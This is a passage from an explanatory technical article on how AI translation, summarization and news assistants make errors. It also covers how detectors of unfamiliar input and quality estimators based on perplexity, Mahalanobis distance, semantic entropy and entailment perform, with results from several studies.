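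The most serious reported cases come from the US asylum system. Translators and campaigners told Context that names had been turned into months of the year, pronouns mixed up and time frames given incorrectly. Ariel Koren, who founded the translators' network Respond Crisis Translation, said one of its translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his Afghan cases. These are practitioners' accounts, not measurements. The 40% estimate may be too high, because people may be more likely to call in a human translator once something has gone wrong, and Koren's organisation offers an alternative to machine translation. Nobody outside the system knows how widely officials and contractors use such tools. The accounts also date from 2023, and machine translation has improved a good deal since.

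Ambiguities in the languages could explain some of the errors. Dari, one of the main languages of Afghanistan, has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and so does Haitian Creole, in which Koren also reported significant problems. A system that translates one sentence at a time has to guess which is meant. "Asad" is both a common man's name in Afghanistan and a month in the Afghan calendar. Lost context often makes such ambiguities harder to resolve. Models have also had less opportunity to learn how to resolve them, because there is far less text online in Dari and Haitian Creole than in English. Unfamiliar input is therefore a more plausible cause here than in the cases from encyclopedias and science, although the accounts are too brief to show how much it contributed.

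### When the facts have changed

AI assistants that answer news questions do something close to summarization, because they search for articles and condense them. The task is still question answering, though, so an assistant can fail by choosing a bad article as well as by misreading one. One of the largest studies of their errors is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June of that year, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

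The 45% figure covers more than factual errors, because the journalists also assessed sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own value judgements. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers it had significant issues, such as a missing source or a link to an article that didn't support the claim. Gemini raised that average considerably, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of all answers, and between 18 and 22% for each assistant, which makes accuracy the better figure to compare with errors in summaries.

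The assistants were improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% in about six months, although the earlier round used paid versions of some of the assistants. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

Many of the errors concerned facts that had changed. In late May 2025, broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?", and ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave an answer naming Pope Francis, who had died in April. Copilot even included the date of his death. This distribution shift came from a change in the world. The question itself is very common, so a program that compared it with the training data would find nothing unusual.

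The results for individual questions show the same problem. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of the answers on how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a number that rose for weeks, and in 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Sometimes the assistant used an old article as if it were current. Copilot told the BBC that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. This is an error of lost context, since the article may have been correct when the BBC published it.

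In other cases, the source was current and clear. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" when she had said "savage pay cuts". Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotations. Changing a quotation the model has just retrieved is an ordinary error, however recent the news. These examples do not show how many of the 20% of answers with accuracy problems relied on old facts and how many misread their sources.

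### Where unfamiliar input is a plausible suspect

The Georgetown and Washington researchers also examined unaltered summaries by the models. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini two 25-second videos of the staged accident, five times each, and got 20 summaries of about 305 words. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 details the researchers considered central. Nineteen of the 20 didn't mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. Centrum.cz reports that 70% of ChatGPT's summaries and 50% of Gemini's contained invented details, and that all of Gemini's contained a critical inaccuracy, compared with 30% of ChatGPT's.

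The experiment can't show whether unfamiliar input or lost context caused the omissions. The researchers made the videos in the computer game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which may seem like unusual input, although recordings of that game are plentiful online. Context could have been lost because many systems process a video as a series of still frames, and a brief impact could fall between two of them. That would not explain why 18 of the 20 summaries also left out what happened next, when the pedestrian lay on the ground and got up again. The experiment also can't provide a general omission rate, least of all for summaries of text, because it used only two nearly identical videos.

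The best evidence that unfamiliar text lowers quality is still the experiment by Ren and colleagues, who ran the same summarizer on BBC articles and on chats. Its weakness is that chats may be harder for any model to summarize, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that they are. GPT-4o found unfaithful content in 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's chat summaries and 17% of its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, even though Llama was trained on a much wider range of text than Ren and colleagues' summarizer.

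A fairer test would train one model on news and another on chats, then test each on both kinds of text. In the earlier example, the news-trained model makes errors on 5% of news articles and 40% of chats. If a similar model trained on chats made errors on 25% of them, unfamiliarity would account for only 15 of those 40 percentage points, and the rest would come from the difficulty of chats.

### How much a detector of unfamiliar input could catch

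Detecting unfamiliar input can protect users even from errors that the unfamiliarity didn't cause. If a detector flags an unfamiliar chat and the service withholds the summary, the user avoids any error in it, including one that a chat-trained model would also have made. Suppose a service uses the news-trained model to summarize 700 news articles and 300 chats, and 35 of the news summaries and 120 of the chat summaries contain errors. A perfect detector would flag every chat and no news articles. The service would then withhold 120 of the 155 summaries with errors, along with 180 good ones.

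Now suppose the provider trains a new model on both kinds of text, and its error rates are 5% on news and 25% on chats. It makes 35 errors on the news and 75 on the chats, 110 in all, which is a clear improvement. But because the chats are no longer unfamiliar, the same perfect detector flags nothing, and all 110 errors reach users. Broader training can thus reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch by detecting unfamiliar input.

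A detector that uses only the input also can't distinguish a good output from a bad one. It would give all three summaries of the Mill Lane notice the same score, because they have the same source. It could still help with rare languages, damaged documents and other inputs on which a model often fails. To catch the balloons, the altered quotation and the exaggerated diabetes finding, a service would have to examine the output as well.

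## Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A real detector, unlike the hypothetical one that flagged every chat and no news articles, has to use numbers that a service can compute, such as those a language model produces as it runs. The easiest to obtain is the probability the model assigns to its own output, but it is a poor guide to whether the input was familiar. The vectors inside the model are a much better guide, at least when the model learned its task from a narrow collection of texts.

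### Why confident wording proves little

We might expect a model to assign lower probabilities to the words it writes when the source is unlike its training data. This would raise the output's perplexity, and a service could flag any output above a set threshold. Researchers have long used the same idea with classifiers, treating a low probability for the best label as a sign that the input may be unfamiliar.

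Ren and colleagues tested how well the perplexity of summaries from their PEGASUS model, fine-tuned on BBC articles from XSum, separated BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The AUROC was 0.424, which is worse than chance, so the model tended to be slightly more confident on articles from publishers it had not been fine-tuned on. Perplexity worked better on text that differed more from BBC news, with an AUROC of 0.909 for Reddit stories and 0.851 for chat dialogues.

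Model confidence was even worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs in translation. For an English-French model, the AUROC was 0.343 for IT texts, 0.359 for subtitles and 0.363 for medical texts. The model was usually more confident about these texts than about sentences held out from its own training collection, although it translated the held-out sentences better.

Part of the reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one at each step. The model reserves no probability for the case where it can't interpret the source, so a bad token can get most of the probability because the others score even lower. For example, the court-trained model's wrong translation of the greengrocer's sign had a lower perplexity than the correct one. Perplexity can also be high when a familiar article allows many good summaries.

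### Measuring distance inside the model

Ren and colleagues' alternative uses embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a model represents text internally. Both of their models have an encoder, which reads the source, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each consists of a stack of layers, and the final layer produces one vector per token. The method has five steps:

1. Average the encoder's final-layer vectors h₁ to h_L over the L tokens of the source. This gives a single vector for the whole input: z = (h₁ + … + h_L) / L.
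2. Do this for many in-domain texts and fit a Gaussian to the results. A Gaussian is a bell curve. In many dimensions it has a mean vector μ, which marks the centre, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. Do the same for a broad sample of web text, which gives a background Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀.
4. For a new input, compute the Mahalanobis distance to each Gaussian: MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), and MD₀(z) in the same way with μ₀ and Σ₀.
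5. Subtract to get the relative Mahalanobis distance: RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the familiar texts differ among themselves. If BBC articles vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, a departure in the second direction counts for more than an equal departure in the first. In one dimension, the formula reduces to (z − μ)² / σ², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

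Suppose an embedding is a single number, the in-domain texts have mean 0 and variance 1, and the background has mean 4 and variance 4. An input at z = 1 has a distance of 1 from the in-domain texts and (1 − 4)² / 4 = 2.25 from the background. Its relative distance is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, and the negative value means it looks more like the in-domain texts than like the web in general. An input at z = 3 has a relative distance of 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, so it looks unfamiliar.

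The subtraction can also make a distant input look familiar. Inputs at z = −3 and z = 3 both have a plain distance of 9 from the in-domain mean. But the input at z = −3 has a distance of 12.25 from the background, so its relative distance is −3.25 and it appears more familiar than the input at z = 1. This would be reasonable for a BBC article that is more typical of the BBC's style than most, but it would be a mistake for a text that resembles neither the BBC nor the web sample, so the background has to be broad.

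The output gets its own score. Averaging the decoder's final-layer vectors over the generated tokens gives an output embedding, and the remaining steps are nearly the same. The in-domain Gaussian comes from human-written summaries or translations, but the background Gaussian comes from texts that the model itself generates from web pages, so the provider doesn't have to pay people to summarize those pages. This may also make the two Gaussians differ more, because the model's outputs on unfamiliar pages often have faults that human-written texts lack.

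This adds very little computing time, because the model produces the vectors anyway. It can also help locate the unfamiliar part of an input. Ren and colleagues took a news article with tweets in the middle, removed one sentence at a time, and recomputed the relative distance. Removing a tweet lowered the distance, while removing a sentence of the main text raised it.

### A classifier instead of a distance

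A provider could also train a classifier to tell in-domain embeddings from embeddings of a sample of web text. Ren and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. The higher this sum, called the logit, the more the text looks like the web sample.

The two methods are closely related. If both collections really follow Gaussians and are equally large, Bayes' rule gives the log odds that a text comes from the background as

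log odds = ½ × RMD(z) + constant

If the two Gaussians also have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel. In the one-dimensional example, if both variances are 1, the relative distance is z² − (z − 4)² = 8z − 16. This is a straight line, the kind of function logistic regression learns. The relative distance is more flexible because each collection can have its own covariance.

The classifier separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles slightly better than the relative distance did, but it was worse at showing how unfamiliar a text was. News from other publishers mostly had relative distances between those of BBC articles on one side and those of Reddit stories and chats on the other, while the classifier's scores for other news and for chats largely overlapped. This is probably because the classifier learns only to distinguish BBC articles from everything else. It can do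 that with any feature that identifies a BBC article, and a CNN article may lack that feature as clearly as a chat does. A service needs to know how unfamiliar a text is, because it may want to keep the summaries of CNN articles, which raters found nearly as good as those of BBC articles, and withhold the much worse summaries of chats.

### Detection results

Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussians for the summarizer to 10,000 BBC articles and 10,000 web pages. These are the AUROCs for separating BBC test articles from four other kinds of text. Newsroom is a collection of articles from 38 news publishers.

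| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Perplexity, average of ten runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| Distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Distance, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
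| Classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Almost any score can distinguish a chat from a BBC article. The methods differ mainly on news from other publishers, where the relative distance of the output reached 0.958 for CNN and the Daily Mail. Subtracting the background raised the input score most, from 0.651 to 0.828. The output distinguished these articles better than the input did. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from human-written ones.

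The row with ten runs shows Monte Carlo dropout, a simple kind of ensemble that generates several outputs, each with different random parts of the network switched off. The average perplexity of these outputs is usually a better signal than the perplexity of a single one, but ten runs take ten times as long and still did no better than chance on CNN and the Daily Mail. A deep ensemble, which consists of several separately trained models, takes even more computation. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) compared deep ensembles with density methods, which estimate how common texts like the input are among the familiar ones. The density methods, such as the Mahalanobis distance, were often better at detecting unfamiliar input and needed much less computation. The tests covered translation, summarization and question answering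 with two encoder-decoder models, T5 and BART.

For the English-French translator, Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to 100,000 in-domain examples and another 100,000 from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.97 for IT texts, subtitles, the Koran and Reddit comments, and 0.840 for medical texts. For this translator, the input usually worked slightly better than the output. Results were similar when the background was single sentences from ordinary web pages, so the method doesn't seem to depend much on which broad sample the provider picks.

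### The law texts

In the translation test, detection appeared to fail completely on one collection, a set of legal texts. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 0.389, so legal sentences tended to look more familiar than held-out ones. The plain distance (0.511) and the classifier (0.485) did no better than chance.

But the model translated these texts best, with an average BLEURT score of 0.781, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences. A service that relied on the relative distance would have correctly shown most of these translations.

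Ren and colleagues found a likely explanation in the vocabulary. Of the distinct words in the legal texts, 48.8% also appeared in a sample of the training data, a higher share than for any other collection, including the held-out sentences (45.4%). When they also counted sequences of up to four words, the overlap was 7.7% for the legal texts, 8.3% for the held-out sentences and only 2.8% for the Koran. The parliamentary debates and United Nations documents in WMT's training collections use much of the same official language as laws. The legal texts were out-of-distribution only in that they came from a different collection, so the poor AUROC seems to be due more to how they were labeled than to the score.

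The news articles from 2014 show the opposite problem. The relative distance identified them as different fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.798, but their translations averaged a BLEURT score of 0.731, also higher than the held-out sentences. BLEURT scores are not strictly comparable between collections, since formulaic sentences such as those in laws are easier to match to a reference. Even so, a rule that withheld everything unfamiliar would have hidden many good translations of news.

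Unfamiliar sources and bad outputs often occur together, but not always. Subtitles, the Koran, IT texts and Reddit comments were the easiest to detect as unfamiliar, and they also had the lowest BLEURT scores. A measure of output quality may still be a poor detector of unfamiliar sources. When Ren and colleagues used the reference-free version of COMET to detect unfamiliar collections, its AUROCs were between 0.435 and 0.724. To predict quality, they combined the distance with perplexity.

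### Does the method hold up?

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this experiment. The researchers also fine-tuned PEGASUS on XSum, but left out ForumSum, one of the original dialogue collections, because it has since been retracted. The main summarization results held up. Perplexity again did worse than chance on CNN and the Daily Mail, with an AUROC of 0.417, and the relative distance of the output reached 0.934.

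The translation results replicated less well. When Hofmann and colleagues trained a model of the same type on the same data, perplexity did about as well as most of the distance scores. The table shows perplexity's AUROCs for the two models, alongside those for relative distance in the 2022 experiment.

| Text | Perplexity, 2022 model | Perplexity, 2026 model | Relative distance of the input, 2022 model |
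|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.343 | 0.913 | 0.959 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 | 0.969 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.731 | 0.840 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.957 |
| News from 2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.798 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.451 | 0.389 |

Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation better than summarization because the source sentence limits the choice of words. If there are only a few good translations, a low probability is more likely to indicate a problem. This may explain the difference between the two tasks, but it can't explain why perplexity failed on IT texts with one translator and succeeded with another. The 2022 model was trained for 2 million steps, and the 2026 model for 100,000 with a different algorithm. The longer training may have made the older model more confident about everything, though nobody seems to have tested this. A provider should test perplexity on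 the model it will use, because results from a similar model may not carry over.

Hofmann and colleagues also point out a weakness in the averaging step. In their toy example, every text has two tokens, and each token has an embedding of two numbers. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The tokens of unfamiliar texts are far from those of familiar texts, but all the texts average out to roughly (0, 0), so a distance based on averages can't separate them. Something similar could happen with a chain of emails in which one message is very formal and another very casual.

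Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with several weighted averages and learns which tokens to emphasize. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, this raised the AUROC of the input score from 0.690 with the plain Mahalanobis distance to 0.975, without using any web text to fit the detector. If the service sets the threshold so that 95% of BBC articles pass as familiar, 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles also pass under the plain distance, compared with 13% under AP-OOD.

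In translation, the gain over perplexity was small. With the same kind of threshold, about 70% of sentences from the other collections still passed as familiar on average, compared with 77% for perplexity. A single sentence gives a detector little information, and some of these collections, such as the legal texts, may not be worth flagging. Hofmann and colleagues add that success on a few datasets may not carry over to other unfamiliar texts, since most of the texts users could send remain untested.

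### Large decoder-only models

Most current language models have no separate encoder. These decoder-only models use a single stack of layers to read the prompt and write the answer. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on these models too, but didn't test it on them.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested distance scores on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's vector to represent the whole text. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance separated film reviews, the familiar texts, from other material, such as factual questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. A harder test used requests to a bank and treated only some types of request as familiar. For example, "I would like to make a transfer" might be familiar and "What is in my bank accounts?" unfamiliar. Here the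 AUROC was 0.896 for the smallest model and 0.951 for the largest. These were classification tasks, so the results show that the vectors of large models contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but not that this information predicts bad summaries or translations.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether distance can identify bad outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which is harder than identifying unfamiliar inputs. Its measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is based on how the average quality of the remaining outputs changes as a system rejects the most doubtful ones first. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. Distances based on one averaged vector per text, including the relative distance, scored close to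 zero or below on most of the eleven datasets. The law texts suggest that this is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results because a distance can separate two kinds of text almost perfectly without showing which outputs are bad.

Vazhentsev and colleagues improved on this by measuring the distance of each generated token separately. They collected responses that had passed a quality check and fitted a Gaussian to the vectors of their tokens in each layer of the model. For a new response, they computed each token's distance from the Gaussian in each layer and averaged over the tokens, which gave one number per layer. A linear regression, trained on responses of known quality, then predicted the new response's quality from these numbers. The distance therefore measured whether a response was like earlier good ones, rather than whether a text was like the training data.

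They combined this prediction with the probability of the whole output and tested the result on Llama. They judged the summaries by ROUGE and by AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a text agrees with its source. With ROUGE, the prediction rejection ratio was 0.395 on BBC articles and 0.486 on chats. The output's probability alone reached 0.452 on chats, so the distance added little there. With AlignScore, which is closer to measuring faithfulness, the ratios were only 0.187 and 0.297. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the ratio was only 0.048, well below the 0.242 for perplexity. The method would be practical for a provider, since it added only about 5 to 8% to the running time, but its benefit for summaries looks uneven.

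The regression was also less reliable on new kinds of text. When the researchers trained it on other datasets and tested it on chats, its ratio by ROUGE fell from 0.486 to 0.413, below that of the output's probability alone. It transferred much better to multiple-choice questions. Such a score would be most useful for inputs unlike a service's rated examples, but its advantage over the output's probability may disappear there.

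### When the distance points the wrong way

Distance can even rank texts backwards. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used small decoder-only models with up to 4 billion parameters to detect toxic messages by their distance from non-toxic ones. On one collection of hate speech, distance had an AUROC of 0.444, where 0.5 is chance, so toxic messages tended to look more familiar than harmless ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain some information about toxicity.

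Toxic messages can be closer to the reference on average than harmless ones, even when their centre is further away, because they vary less. A group's mean squared distance from the reference is the squared distance between its centre and the reference centre, plus the group's variance around its own centre. Suppose the reference centre is 0. Harmless messages with mean 0 and variance 1 then have a mean squared distance of 0 + 1 = 1, while toxic messages with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 have one of 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. The toxic messages are so alike that most of them fall within the range of the harmless ones. Saghir found this pattern in the hate speech data, in two other collections of toxic messages, and when looking for ironic tweets.

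This isn't a general rule. The same distance ranked spam and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards in the right direction. In ten other evaluations, it was better than chance in five and inconclusive in the other five. Detecting toxic messages is also a different problem from detecting unfamiliar documents. But narrow, repetitive text is common in real use. Automated delivery notices, for example, could form a tight cluster inside the range of ordinary emails. Providers therefore need to test a distance score on examples of what they want to catch.

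Saghir also shows that length can make a detector look better than it is. Another distance-based score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When he compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. Chats are usually much shorter than BBC articles, so length may account for some of Ren and colleagues' nearly perfect results on chats.

### Does a general-purpose model have familiar text?

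All these methods need a collection of familiar texts to compare inputs with. The choice is obvious for a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles but not for a general-purpose model, and some researchers doubt that the idea of familiar text still applies to such models. *LUNA* (2023), which presents a framework for analysing language models, notes that their training data are often inaccessible or too large to explore. It adds that the usual notion of distribution shift is less applicable because these models have no clearly defined task boundaries. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers train large models in several phases on different data, so it is unclear which phase should define what is familiar.

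The practical part of the objection is hard to dispute. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) also calls it impractical to estimate the necessary statistics from a large model's training data. Even with full access to those data, the statistics might not be very useful. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that a model may perform badly on some tasks its training data cover, so an input's closeness to those data would not guarantee a good answer.

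One reply is to measure distance from the texts on which the provider tested the service. Saghir similarly defines an unfamiliar input as one that differs from the texts expected in deployment, whether or not the model saw similar ones in training. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this is feasible. LLaMA had presumably read many factual questions during training, yet distance from a reference set of film reviews still separated those questions from the reviews. With this kind of reference, a high score means that the provider has no test results for similar texts. That is a good reason for caution, but the model may still handle the text well. The provider can test the service on such texts and add them to the reference if the results are acceptable.

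Fine-tuning a general model can also restore a clear reference for what is familiar, such as a company's own insurance letters. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) claims in its title that a fine-tuned model can itself detect unfamiliar inputs. This doesn't help the many services that use a general model without fine-tuning it.

Other methods don't compare inputs with the training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues use a comparison with earlier good responses, which requires a supply of rated outputs. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* treats each next token as a classification and measures how close the model came to choosing a different one. This requires no collection of familiar examples, but it measures how settled the output is, so the provider can't use it to tell whether the input was unusual.

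Access to the vectors is a separate obstacle. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids internal signals because many models do not expose them, and because computing scores from them can take a lot of computation even for open models. A provider that rents a model over the internet typically receives only text and perhaps some token probabilities. It could run users' inputs through a separate, open embedding model and measure distances between those vectors. This would still show that a text is unlike those the provider tested, but the distances would come from a model that did not write the summary or translation.

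## Can the quality of an output be predicted without a correct answer to compare?

A live service has no human reference, but it has the source, the output and often numbers from the model that wrote the output. Researchers have built confidence scores from all three. Some of these scores need almost no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway. Others need a second model, which may take as much computation to run as the first.

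### Why a good translation can have a low probability

Perplexity is a poor guide to whether an input is familiar, but it partly predicts output quality. For Ren and colleagues' summaries of BBC articles, lower perplexity correlated with higher human ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.256), which means perplexity ordered about 63% of pairs of summaries as the raters did. The correlation isn't stronger partly because most texts have many good translations and summaries.

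Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, explain the problem with the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen". One training example translates it as "I will begin" and another as "I will start". Suppose that after "I will", the model gives "begin" a probability of p and "start" a probability of 1 − p. The training loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimize, is then the sum over the two examples:

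−ln p − ln(1 − p)

Suppose a word has two correct translations, and each appears once in the training data. If the model gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total loss is 4.6. The loss is lowest, at 1.4, when each gets 0.5, so training pushes the model towards that split. If a sentence contains ten such choices, a flawless translation gets a probability of at most 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A translation may get a low probability because the model can't interpret the source, or only because there are many ways to say the same thing.

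An earlier method by the same researchers adds up the probabilities of all the leading candidates at each step. Both "begin" and "start" would score 1.0, as they should. But "lawyer" on the greengrocer's sign would also score 1.0 if the model gave it 0.55 and "avocado" 0.45, because the method treats all leading candidates as correct.

A newer method, the Sigmoid Head, adds a second output layer to the model. This layer scores each token separately between 0 and 1, so two synonyms can both score close to 1. Training treats the actual next token as correct and ten others as wrong, but never uses the model's leading candidates as wrong examples, since these may be synonyms. The extra layer needs little computing time but requires access to the model's internal vectors. A model that reads "avocat" as "lawyer" where it means "avocado" would probably still give "lawyer" a high score.

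Dinh and Niehues tested both methods on Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. For its own English-German translations, the correlation with quality was 0.148 for ordinary probability, 0.414 for the summed probabilities and 0.468 for the Sigmoid Head, where 1 would be perfect. The quality scores came from an automatic metric, so these figures may be too high or too low. When Tower scored other systems' translations, which people had rated, the correlations averaged only 0.058, 0.170 and 0.217 over four language pairs. Both methods predicted quality better than ordinary probability did, but still only weakly.

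### Comparing several attempts

A service can also have the model write several versions of the same summary or translation, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the versions disagree, the model's uncertainty is probably high. One measure of disagreement is sequence entropy, the average negative log-probability of the sampled versions.

In Dinh and Niehues' English-German test, sampling ten outputs per translation to calculate sequence entropy was not worth the effort. Sequence entropy had a correlation with quality of 0.093 for Tower and 0.106 for OLMo, a small general-purpose model, compared with 0.148 and 0.195 for the probability of a single output. Like single-output probability, sequence entropy handles synonyms poorly, because it treats two wordings of the same meaning as different answers.

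Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) to measure a model's uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. A second model compares several versions of an output and groups those that imply each other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the total probability, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose a model writes ten equally probable summaries of the Mill Lane notice, all worded differently. If we count every wording as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.3, whatever the summaries mean. Semantic entropy groups the summaries by meaning instead. If all ten tell Mill Lane residents to keep boiling their water, there is one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If six say this and four say that only Mill Lane's water is safe, the semantic entropy is 0.67.

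Kuhn and colleagues developed the method for question answering, where most answers are short. It is harder to apply to summaries of long articles. Two good summaries may mention different facts, so neither implies the other and the method treats them as disagreeing. Generating ten versions also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the second model has to compare up to 45 pairs. Sampling also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all ten translations of the greengrocer's sign mention a lawyer, the semantic entropy is 0 even though the translations are wrong.

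### Checking a summary against its source

Some language models can check a summary for hallucinations directly. Developers train them on pairs of texts labeled by whether the first implies the second. Given an article and its summary, such a model estimates the probability that the article implies the summary. A service can use this probability, which researchers call an entailment score, as a confidence score.

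For the hospital letter about Mr Hughes, the check should catch the invented appointment but miss the omitted warning about dizziness, because everything in the summary that leaves out the warning follows from the letter.

Reversing the check, to test whether the summary implies everything in the letter, would expose the omission. But it would also reject every other summary, because all summaries leave something out. The reversed check is more promising for translations, which should leave nothing out, provided that the checking model can handle both languages.

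### Adding distance to perplexity

Ren and colleagues combined perplexity with relative distance, described in the previous section, which measures how much an input or output differs from familiar texts. They expected the two to complement each other because perplexity is high if the source is ambiguous or allows many wordings, while distance is high if the model has had little training on similar text. Perplexity can therefore be low for a chat even if the model has never learned to summarize chats, or high for a familiar kind of article.

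The two scores have different scales, so the researchers converted each one to a percentile rank before adding them. If a score is in place R in a list of N scores, from least to most suspicious, its percentile rank is R / N × 100. Imagine five texts whose summaries people have rated from 1 to 5. The percentile ranks are in brackets:

| Text | Rating | Perplexity | Relative distance | Sum of ranks |
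|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a rail strike | 5 | 1.9 (60) | −40 (20) | 80 |
| Football report from another publisher | 4 | 1.6 (40) | 5 (60) | 100 |
| Court report | 3 | 3.2 (100) | −10 (40) | 140 |
| Group chat | 2 | 1.3 (20) | 90 (100) | 120 |
| Forum story | 1 | 2.5 (80) | 60 (80) | 160 |

If the service shows only the two summaries with the lowest perplexity, readers get the football summary and the bad chat summary. If it selects by distance, they get the rail strike summary and the mediocre court summary. If it selects by the sum, they get the two best. Over all ten pairs of summaries, Kendall's tau is 0 for perplexity, 0.6 for distance and 0.8 for the sum, whose only error is ranking the chat summary above the court summary.

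Percentile ranks require no ratings, only a list of earlier scores to compare each new one with. The researchers' other method, linear regression, learns how much weight to give perplexity, the distance of the input and the distance of the output. They trained it on a tenth of the examples, using ROUGE to measure the quality of summaries. A provider would need reference summaries to train the regression, but not to use it afterwards.

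These are the Kendall's tau values between each score and the human ratings, with 100 summaries for each kind of text:

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chats | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
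| Perplexity and output distance, summed ranks | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both distances, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

The regression did best over all the texts, and it took much less computation than the entailment score, which needs a separate model. But the last column is easy to misread, because 60,000 of the 79,800 possible pairs among the 400 summaries combine different kinds of text. A score can therefore do well there just by separating chats and Reddit stories, whose summaries were much worse on average, from the other texts. The clearest example is the distance of the input, which was almost useless for ranking summaries of the same kind of text but beat perplexity over all 400.

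The output distance didn't help with BBC articles either. Its value was 0.053, and with only 100 summaries, anything below about 0.13 could easily be due to chance. Perplexity alone ranked the BBC summaries slightly better than either combination did, so a service that receives only familiar news would gain little from adding distance.

However, the combinations did more than tell the kinds of text apart. Averaged over the four separate columns, tau is 0.15 for perplexity, 0.25 for entailment and 0.26 for the regression. Most of the regression's improvement over perplexity comes from CNN and Daily Mail articles and chats, which suggests that it is useful on unfamiliar text, where a service needs it most. By this measure, it has almost no advantage over the entailment score, except that it takes less computation.

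For the English-French translator, tau with BLEURT over all the collections was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.336 for the reference-free version of COMET and 0.361 for the summed ranks of perplexity and input distance. On held-out sentences from the training collection, the summed ranks reached 0.321, barely above the 0.309 for perplexity alone. Here too, the gain from adding input distance comes largely from mixing different kinds of text.

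### Estimators that learn from human ratings

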